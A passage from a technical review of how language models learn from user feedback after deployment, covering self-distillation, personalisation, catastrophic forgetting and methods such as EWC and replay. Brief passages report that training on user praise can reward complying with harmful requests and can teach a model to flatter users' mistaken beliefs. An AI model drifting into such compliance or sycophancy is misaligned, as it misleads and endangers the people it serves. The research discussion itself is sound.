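| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

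The larger model improved on everything. The smaller one improved far more on open-ended requests, but lost more than a tenth of its mathematics and coding score. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, mostly made small gains. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected conversations, its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large, and its mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

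Supervised fine-tuning on the same logged answers made Qwen3-4B much worse. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, from 9.0 to 3.1 in mathematics and coding, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, whether or not the user liked the answer. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and in more than half of the conversations the user was dissatisfied with something. The logged answers were therefore poor examples to imitate, and this was not a fair comparison of the two methods. It does show that SDPO's gains did not come from copying those answers.

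Although the users in this experiment were real, language models graded AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and a program checked IFEval. Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. For example, Qwen3-8B's 1.1-point improvement on IFEval amounts to about six more prompts out of 541. Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval is too large to dismiss as chance.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another selection from WildChat, and its scores fell from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval, from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval and from 62.3 to 60.5 on MMLU-Pro. Its answers to new requests also beat the logged ones less often than before. Ministral3-14B, a larger model, declined on all four measures too. These figures are averages over five training runs.

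The conflicting results have several possible causes. Li and colleagues trained an adapter, chose their examples differently and compared complete distributions instead of single tokens. They were also testing SDPO as a competitor to their own method, and they kept its original learning rate, which Kleine Buening and colleagues had chosen by trying four values on Qwen3-4B. None of this obviously explains why two models scored lower on every measure. It is still uncertain whether training on unprocessed replies from real users improves a model.

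### Learning one simulated user's tastes

The results for personalisation are much stronger, but the users were language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on its replies. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95 per cent after 200. The trained model also matched and sometimes beat the original when the original had a full description of the user in its prompt.

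With 16 interactions per update, 50 interactions make only about three updates. Fifty interactions are enough, though Cursor's Tab needs far more feedback to learn from clicks, because a short reply about style can change the probabilities of hundreds of tokens in the right direction at once.

In another test, the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. The team also taught Qwen3-8B three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise, and short, direct answers with little formatting. The model kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones, but the three are similar, so this was an easy test of remembering. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge here because the smaller Qwen models were too unreliable.

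These were close to ideal conditions. The simulated user was told to comment briefly, and only on how well the answer suited its preferences. The judge worked from the same description of the user and was told to ignore factual correctness. A win rate of 95 per cent therefore shows that the model had picked up the style, but not whether its summaries were still accurate.

### Combining scores with hints

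Many replies contain a verdict but no correction. "Thanks, looks good" shows that an answer was satisfactory but gives the teacher nothing to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore separate these two kinds of signal in *OpenClaw-RL*, their system for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The signals come from whatever follows the agent's action, such as a user's reply or a program's output.

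The evaluative signal is a score. A judge model reads the action and what came next, votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority becomes the reward. The directive signal is a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge decides whether the reply contains one and, if so, rewrites it as a short hint. The system then scores the original answer again with the hint in view, much as SDPO does with the raw reply. Training adds the two losses, by default with equal weight:

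total loss = loss from the reward + loss from the hint

Every scored turn contributes to the first term, but only turns with a usable hint contribute to the second.

Learning from hints can be unstable because the logarithm in the advantage has no lower limit. If a hint cuts a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.0001, the advantage is −8.7, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem partly by choosing among hints when the judge has produced several. Their system compares the model's four most likely tokens at each position with and without each hint, and picks the hint that changes them least. It also caps the size of the difference in log probability. With the cap of 1 they used for personal agents, the comma's −2.5 would count as −1. In a separate test with tools, answers kept getting longer without a cap until half of them reached the length limit,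 compared with a fifth with the cap.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users who shared one model with 4 billion weights. A student wanted homework without bold type or numbered lists, so that it would not look AI-written. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done". The team counted the sessions until the model's first answer suited the user three times in a row. The combined method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. It also took fewer sessions than two external-memory systems.

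Hints alone were slow for Wang and colleagues partly because they could use only the replies in which the judge found a correction. A correction contains more information than a score, but there are fewer corrections to learn from. Counting tokens or spotting bold type is also simple enough to learn from a score. Detailed critiques did well for Kara and Ersoy, whose critic commented on every attempt.

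Hint quality also mattered. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the average from about 12.5 sessions to 16.1, slightly worse than using scores alone. Looking at four candidate tokens per position instead of only the token in the answer had a larger effect, reducing the sessions needed from 31.0 to 10.3. This may matter for SDPO because Kleine Buening and colleagues used the single-token version, which gives the right gradient on average but makes each estimate noisy.

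### How useful are real replies?

Real users give less usable feedback than simulated ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. By this standard, 97.0 per cent of the simulated feedback was fully usable, compared with 50.4 per cent of the feedback from real users in WildFB. Matching the two sets by type of task changed the figures only slightly, to 96.7 and 54.0 per cent. WildFB is a selection of messages that contain feedback, so the usable share of ordinary logs is probably lower.

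Praise can be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages in long conversations, but very little of it was positive. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. Training on such praise would reward the model for complying. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO does not distinguish these users from honest ones.

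Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and then fine-tuned smaller models on the results. With WildChat complaints, Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, rose from 6.09 to 6.86, compared with 6.38 when GPT-4o-mini had not seen the complaints. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, training on answers written with the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on answers written without them raised it to 28.0. They suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that learning from complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following its instructions.

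Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 70 per cent of cases without the feedback and 89 per cent with it. For a small model, the figures were 26 and 53 per cent. They argue that earlier work missed this benefit because of faulty automatic judges. They tested a strong judge model on cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. Without seeing the feedback, the judge preferred that revision to the other only 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one.

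Liu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. On LMSYS, their scoring model scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher in 48 per cent of comparisons when it was given the complaint, and in 19 per cent when it was not. The judges in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are not given users' complaints either, so these benchmarks may miss some of what the model learned through SDPO.

Still, Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a problem as fixed when the revision does what the feedback asked, which favours a model that has read the feedback. An automatic grader made this judgment, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations. The models also revised their answers in context, without changing their weights. The results are good evidence that users know things a model cannot work out by itself, but they don't show that training on those things will improve its answers to other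 people.

### Deciding whom a correction applies to

Some feedback is clear but would still be wrong to teach a shared model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each piece of critical feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified 47.9 per cent as applying to everyone. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86 per cent of them.

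SDPO has no setting for how broadly a user's feedback should apply. An update changes what the model does after one request, and how far the change spreads to other requests depends on how the network generalises. The user who wanted a formal email may have wanted formality only in that email, in all work emails or in everything the model writes. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the lesson to carry over to future work emails, which is sensible if only one person uses the model. In a model with many users, the same update would also make emails more formal for people who like them casual.

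Li and colleagues try to decide how widely feedback should apply before training on it. The model splits a user's reply into separate points and compares each with the original task. A point is a Fix if every valid answer would have to satisfy it, a Spec if it is compatible with the task but a valid answer could do without it, and Null if it gives no reliable direction. In their example, a factual correction is a Fix, a request for an analogy with a kitchen is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null. Under this scheme, only Fixes should change the model's default behaviour. Of the points that Qwen3-8B extracted from real users' replies, 19 per cent were Fix, 43 per cent Spec and 38 per cent Null.

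The two useful kinds of feedback go into different adapters. The Generalist learns from the Fix points by self-distillation, with an extra loss that keeps it close to the original model. The Specialist learns from the Spec points. It reads the task and the Generalist's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a small change, which the Generalist makes. After training on real users' feedback, the whole system raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro.

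The benefit of keeping Spec points out of the Generalist's training varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, adding them to the Fix points lowered IFEval from 84.4 to 82.9 and AlpacaEval from 47.0 to 44.6, which erased nearly all the gain from training. This drop is what we would expect if optional requests turned into habits. For Ministral3-14B, adding them made almost no difference. The evidence is clearer that the Specialist needs training examples of answers to leave alone. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score was 57.6, well below the 65.9 it had before any training.

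This system separates what a task requires from what is optional, but it doesn't account for who is asking. The bookkeeper's rule would count as a Spec, since most firms can validly file train tickets under travel. The Specialist may suggest a refinement only when the task or the answer shows that it is relevant, and receipts don't show how this firm bills its clients. The system wouldn't apply the bookkeeper's rule to other firms, but the bookkeeper would have to repeat it every month.

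In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) keep a record of each user as a written list of hypotheses, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. The model writes a separate list for each stretch of conversation, then compares recent lists, merging hypotheses that agree and revising those that later evidence contradicts. During self-distillation, both student and teacher see the current list, and the teacher also sees the user's next message. Because the student already has the list, the weights don't need to store each preference, and the model can learn how to act on such lists in general. In one test, the trained models did about as well for new users as for those in the training data.

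Using the written hypotheses worked slightly better than self-distillation from raw conversation history. With simulated users who had writing style preferences, the hypotheses raised Qwen3.5-4B's win rate over the untrained model from 84.5 to 88.9 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B gained 1.3 points, and a third model lost 0.7. Replacing the history with a single running summary made all three models worse. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to early errors carrying over and recent remarks overwriting older ones that were still valid.

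For the bookkeeper, the list could record that this firm passes travel costs on to clients, with low confidence after one correction and higher confidence after several. It could also wrongly record that the bookkeeper dislikes the travel category. Hwang and colleagues warn about this kind of overgeneralising and recommend letting users correct what a system has inferred about them. They also warn that a model may treat agreement as a preference. If a user praises answers that confirm a mistaken belief, the list may record that the user likes such answers, and each further round of training will make the model more likely to give them.

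## Why new learning overwrites old learning

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, such as arithmetic, French and filing receipts. A gradient computed only from receipts doesn't measure how the update will affect French, so the update can easily change a weight that French depends on.

### Two weights and two tasks

A model with only two weights can show the effect. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes:

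answer = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Training has produced the weights (1, 1), which give 1 + 1 = 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, but the model answers 1, so its error is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input, which is 1 for w1 and 0 for w2. With a learning rate of 0.5, w1 goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and on towards 0, while w2 stays at 1. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 2 to 1.

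The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Training on A and B together finds them, because the error on A raises w2 as w1 falls, but training on B alone never changes w2. The earlier training on A could not have prepared the weights for task B, because any two weights that add up to 2 solve A equally well.

For this model, the damage from one update is easy to calculate:

change in A's answer = −(learning rate × error on B × overlap of the two inputs)

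The overlap is the sum of the products of matching inputs, here 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the first update lowers A's answer by 0.5. If B's input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been zero and training on B would not have changed A's answer. But overlap also makes learning in the weights useful, because it lets the model generalise. A lookup table with a separate entry for every question would never forget, but it could not apply what it learned to a new question. The bookkeeper's rule about train tickets should change how the model handles taxi receipts, and it can do so only if the two overlap inside the network.

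The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the effect in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number 1 until it answered them all, then on 17 involving the number 2. After a single round of the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. It even did badly on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. They also repeated, with a network, an experiment in which people had learned two lists of word pairs in turn. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered half of the first list, but the network had lost almost all of it. The network learned both lists without difficulty when it trained on them together.

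Researchers describe the problem as a trade-off between stability, which is keeping what a network has learned, and plasticity, which is learning something new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the trade-off isn't inherent. They are clearly right about the two-weight model, because (0, 2) solves both tasks. But if a third task has the input (0, 1) and the answer 0, no pair of weights solves all three. Marek and colleagues found both situations in a language model with 6 million weights. After training on 20 tokens per weight, it could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, provided that the new training also penalised changes to its old predictions. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it had nearly run out of capacity, and improving at Spanish made it somewhat worse at English.

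### Measuring what a model loses

The obvious measure of forgetting is the fall in a test score, but an average can hide a lot. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare the same questions before and after training:

forgetting = questions right before and wrong after ÷ all questions

backward transfer = questions wrong before and right after ÷ all questions

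Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but after training it gets ten of the original 80 wrong and ten others right. Its average hasn't changed, yet forgetting and backward transfer are both 10 per cent. Some of these changes are luck. A guessing model gets one question right for every three it gets wrong, so chance accounts for about (0.20 ÷ 3) × 0.20, or 1.3 per cent, which Harmon and colleagues subtract.

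When lessons arrive in a sequence, researchers also want to know whether early ones help with later ones. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, trained a model to keep to its instructions while another model tried to talk it out of them, with a program as the judge. They split 100 scenarios into five groups and tested the model on every group after each stage. If M(j, k) is the score on group k after training up to group j, then:

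forward transfer = average of M(j, k) over all pairs with j before k

forgetting = average over groups 1 to 4 of (best M(j, k) with j at or after k − final M(5, k))

With the self-distillation method SDPO, forward transfer, measured as the pass rate on later scenarios after training on earlier ones, was 61.2 per cent, and forgetting was 4.2 points. The untrained model passed 27.2 per cent of the time, so training on earlier scenarios raised the pass rate on later ones by about 34 points. Forgetting was low partly because all five groups contained the same kind of task, and the figure doesn't measure damage to the model's other abilities.

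That damage can affect unexpected abilities. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on a mixture of legal and general examples. Its scores rose by 0.4 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and by 0.7 per cent for following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. A developer who checked only the first two scores would have missed the forgetting.

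Harmon and colleagues found only low to moderate forgetting in most of the training that companies give their models, less than earlier research had suggested. Culture and general knowledge were among the worst affected areas. But those companies train on large mixed collections of data, whereas lessons from use arrive a few at a time.

### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter, merged it into the weights and started the next fact from the resulting model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the facts, training examples and test questions, GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, and no people gave feedback.

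In the simplest condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats. In another, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with the ordinary rule. Three more conditions used self-distillation, with the fact in the teacher's prompt. The off-policy student trained on answers the teacher had written, and the two on-policy students trained on answers they had written themselves. Forward KL weights the differences between teacher and student by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. After the model had trained on the twentieth fact, the researchers tested it on the first nineteen.

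| Training for each fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, training on repeated statements left 2.9 per cent, while training on varied examples left 36.8 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning did badly when it trained on WildChat's logged answers, but here it trained on correct answers. The distillation teacher was the current model, with any damage from learning earlier facts, so it probably provided worse training material.

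A fact's survival depended much more on how later facts were trained than on how the fact itself was trained. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact, using either a repeated statement or varied examples, and then on ten more facts in either style. When the later ten used repeated statements, the model answered 9.0 per cent of questions about the original fact if that fact had also been repeated, and 7.8 per cent if it had been taught with varied examples. When the later ten used varied examples, the figures were 47.8 and 44.2 per cent respectively. This fits the two-weight model, in which the gradient from B did all the damage to A. Part of the difference between the two later styles may come from the size of the updates, because repeating one sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied text.

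They also tried to reduce interference between the adapters with O-LoRA, a method that penalises overlap between the directions that successive adapters use. The measured overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy on the harder questions rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent, too small a change to count as an improvement. The overlap was already tiny before the penalty, so most of the interference must have come from something this measure doesn't capture.

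Even the best method substantially weakened the model's other abilities. After training on varied examples of only twenty facts, the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had dropped from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports similar losses with a different way of storing updates. After five later updates, the model in that study retained 19.3 per cent of its first task, though rehearsing old material raised that figure a great deal. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points over the whole sequence, including 8.2 points during the first task.

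### Hidden facts and erased facts

A model that answers questions about a fact wrongly may still retain some of what it learned. In 54 cases, O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. Yet typically 69 per cent of the increase in the sentence's log probability from training remained. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model was taught later, so a question about Zorvathine might get an answer that belonged to something else.

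In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on made-up biographies, and then only on biographies of new people. For half of the old people, the answers (towns, employers and so on) were ones that the new biographies never used. Recall of those old facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. It then partly recovered, although the model had not seen any old biographies again, and later slowly declined. The recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

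The explanation uses the same product as the two-weight example. Every question about a hometown has much the same wording, so every old fact overlaps with every new one, and all the old facts move together:

movement of an old fact's internal state ≈ −(shared part of the questions × average error signal from the new facts)

This common shift makes the new answers more probable for every question, including old ones. The new answers then outrank the old answers, which keep their order relative to each other. As the model learns the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere with those too, because the network rescales its internal values to a fixed total size and the shift takes up part of it. Training then partly reverses the shift. Each old fact also undergoes small changes of its own, which training never reverses, and these cause the slow decline.

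Palit and colleagues tested the idea in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text. They removed the strongest direction from the total update to each weight matrix, and most of the lost facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size did not bring them back. Without this edit, old facts recovered only when the new ones were arbitrary. When the new facts had a pattern, such as the kind of product hinting at who makes it, the shift kept helping the model predict them, and further training never reversed it. If this holds in other models, learning that generalises well may be what keeps old knowledge hidden.

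Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar split with an artificial language. They trained a model on the full grammar, then on text that avoided some of the rules. The model soon stopped using those rules, but its ability to understand them in text it was given lasted far longer, often by orders of magnitude. The time until it stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until it stopped understanding the rule was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. A learning rate ten times smaller would therefore delay the first loss tenfold and the second a hundredfold, which favours using a small one. However, a fact the model can't produce is unavailable to its users, even if it is still stored.

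### Do larger models forget less?

A widely cited result suggests that larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained BLOOMZ models on five tasks in turn. Average forgetting of domain knowledge, as a share of the starting score, rose from 9.5 per cent in the model with 1.1 billion weights to 18.4 per cent in the one with 7.1 billion. Fallah and colleagues repeated the conclusion as recently as June 2026.

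It rests on a weak measurement. The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The small model started at 27.2 per cent and the large one at 33.1. Harmon and colleagues' formula for the most a model could forget gives:

small model: (4 × 0.272 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 3 per cent

large model: (4 × 0.331 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 11 per cent

The small model's performance started so low that it had little room to fall. Luo, Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the larger models' performance fell further because it started higher.

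Later work mostly points the other way. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on a dozen kinds of text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original training data. When none of the original data is mixed in, their fitted law is:

rise in loss = A × (new tokens)^β ÷ (number of weights)^α + a small constant

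For legal text, α is 0.78 and β is 0.36, so apart from the constant, doubling the model's size cuts forgetting by about 42 per cent, and doubling the new data raises it by about 28 per cent. Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forget less when they start from the same loss, which they attribute to spare capacity. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, and more training data again increased forgetting.

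The advantage of size seems to fade among larger models. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The bigger models started out better, but they lost just as much of their old ability for each gain on the new task. Thede and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size across seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights, and Harmon and colleagues saw a modest one. So current evidence gives little reason to think that forgetting grows with size. Forgetting shrinks with size among small models, but nobody has shown that making a model bigger than a few billion weights solves the problem.

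### When a network stops learning

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

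In related experiments, Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units had become almost inactive and its weights had grown. Randomly resetting a few little-used units during training prevented the decline.

Language models lose plasticity too, though much more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. Now and then they made a copy, trained it on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned. Every model eventually got slower, and larger ones held out longer:

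blocks of 5 billion tokens before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, it gives around 60 trillion tokens, four times what that model trained on, but this extrapolates to more than 200 times the size of the largest model measured. The decline also appeared when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Silent units and growing weights did not reliably correlate with the decline, and its cause in language models is still unknown.

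One person's corrections are negligible next to such quantities. If a model struggles to learn from its user, any loss of plasticity more likely came from its original training than from the user's corrections. Loss of plasticity is more of a concern in a loop like Cursor's, which takes in billions of tokens every few hours.

### Reciting a fact and using it

A model may remember a lesson and still fail to apply it. O'Neill and colleagues asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that gave the melting rule but didn't conclude that the container would melt passed under lenient grading and failed under strict grading. Right after training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones. The gap was 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

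Repeating the fact for 192 training steps instead of 24 brought no consistent improvement on questions that required using it. When the 192 steps were spread over 24 different ways of stating or asking for the fact, the gap shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though none of the examples showed the fact in use. A bookkeeping model trained on one sentence about train tickets might therefore recite the firm's rule on request but still misfile receipts.

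### Twenty-four examples for one fact

When the prompt stated an invented fact once, O'Neill and colleagues' original model correctly answered 83.3 per cent of the questions that required using it. Getting a fact into the weights in a form the model could use took 24 examples.

A single example is a poor basis for an update because its gradient only captures how to make specific words more probable after a specific prompt. A bigger step would teach those words faster, but it would also do more damage to older knowledge that overlaps with the example. Marek and colleagues found that smaller steps reduced forgetting, up to a point, but halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed.

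A developer can have another model write the 24 versions, as O'Neill and colleagues did, so the user still has to give the correction only once. But that model has to infer what the user meant. If the bookkeeper mentioned only train tickets, the model may wrongly include or exclude taxis, and training will store that mistake in the weights along with the rule.

Experience on the job is harder to multiply because each real episode happens only once. To get more out of each episode, Fallah and colleagues stored it and used it for several updates. With one common reinforcement learning method, results improved as they raised the limit to 25 updates per episode. At 50, training with that method became unstable because the model had changed too much since producing the stored answers, while training with SDPO remained stable.

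## Methods that reduce forgetting

In the two-weight model, training on task B damaged task A because the loss included no term for A. Researchers have tried to limit this damage by penalising changes to the weights that A depends on, rehearsing A, choosing training examples that change the model less, and letting only a few weights change. They tested these methods with correct answers, demonstrations and automatic checks, not with people's reactions during use. The results so far show how well a model keeps old abilities while learning something new, but not whether it would learn the right lesson from a user's reactions.

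### Penalising changes to important weights

A DeepMind team that included Demis Hassabis proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, in December 2016. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching each weight to its old value with a spring, which is stiffer if the old task depends heavily on that weight. While the network learns task B, training minimises:

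loss = loss on B + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over all weights of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. A weight's importance is its Fisher information, which is the squared slope of the log probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight, averaged over task A. If changing a weight has no effect on task A, its importance is zero and training can change it freely.

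In the two-weight model, task A has the input (1, 1), so both weights affect the answer equally and both have importance 1. The old weights are (1, 1). With λ set to 1, training on B minimises:

½ × w1² + ½ × (w1 − 1)² + ½ × (w2 − 1)²

The weights settle at (0.5, 1). The model now outputs 1.5 for A instead of 2, and 0.5 for B instead of 0, so both tasks are off by 0.5. Changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other. With λ at 9, w1 settles at 0.9, which leaves A off by 0.1 and B off by 0.9.

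The weights (0, 2) would solve both tasks, but EWC doesn't select them because each weight would have moved by 1, making the total loss 1, compared with 0.25 at (0.5, 1). The penalty treats each weight separately, so it counts both changes even though a fall in w1 and an equal rise in w2 cancel out on task A. With an extra term for each pair of weights, the penalty here would be ½ × (change in w1 + change in w2)², which is zero at (0, 2), so EWC would find the joint solution. But a model with 4 billion weights has about 8 quintillion pairs, so EWC keeps only the separate terms and stores two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance.

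Keeping an old task while learning a new one is easier in a large network than in this example, because many different settings of its weights solve the same task and one of them probably lies close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. With EWC, it learned new scramblings and retained the old ones. With equally stiff springs on all weights, it couldn't learn the new task properly. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, counting human-level play in a game as 1 point. Without EWC, an agent never learned more than one game and its total stayed below 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned several. These agents also had a separate store of recent experience and a few weights of their own for each game, so their results weren't due to EWC alone.

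For a language model, the old task is everything the model could already do, and nobody has a dataset that covers all of that. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to adapters and estimates importance from substitute data. It reports that the penalty preserved about 4 percentage points more of the old ability than an ordinary adapter did. Broader substitute data protected more, and a stronger penalty made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

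A more recent version penalises movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, instead of estimating each weight's importance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, using reinforcement learning to train an image-reading model with 4 billion weights on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With a standard method called GSPO, the model's scores averaged 70.07 per cent when measured just after it learned each task, but 55.93 per cent at the end of the sequence. With the penalty, the averages were 69.73 per cent and 67.32 per cent.

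Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights brought almost no benefit, with a final score of 56.15 per cent. Penalising the square of each weight's change, as EWC does, gave only 57.36 per cent, because a squared penalty is very small for small changes, and many small changes add up. The successful version uses a penalty proportional to the size of the change. It also raised the average score on eleven other image benchmarks from the original model's 59.5 per cent to 64.3, but the score on one of them, which tests questions about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

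### Rehearsing old material

Replay mixes earlier examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, training on both tasks together reaches (0, 2) because replay measures the error on task A directly, rather than only how far the weights have moved, as EWC does.

Rehearsal requires the developer to keep the old examples and train on them again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of stored material grows in proportion to the number of tasks. With user feedback, privacy is also a problem. The bookkeeper's old receipts show which clients the firm visited and when, and the firm may not want the developer to keep them for years to retrain a model.

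A language model can write its own replay material instead. Marek and colleagues sample text from a copy of the model that they froze before the new training, and add a penalty for changing its predictions on that text:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × KL (old model ‖ new model) on the replay text

Researchers trained a model with 2 million weights to add, reverse digits, sort digits and do remainder arithmetic, one after another. With ordinary training, the model lost each old skill as it learned the next. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot nothing. In a model with 205 million weights, fine-tuned on mathematical text, this self-generated replay protected the original knowledge about as well as replaying the original training data did.

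Marek and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose training data Meta has not published. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model wrote passages resembling its original training text, such as the start of a medical abstract or a program. When the model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, replaying these passages with the KL penalty prevented almost all the forgetting. Another developer's training text worked equally well with the KL penalty. But when they trained the model to predict that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay, probably because it was learning a second new body of text.

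Replay also permits a higher learning rate, because it allows large weight updates without the usual forgetting. But it cannot add capacity, so a model with little capacity left still forgets.

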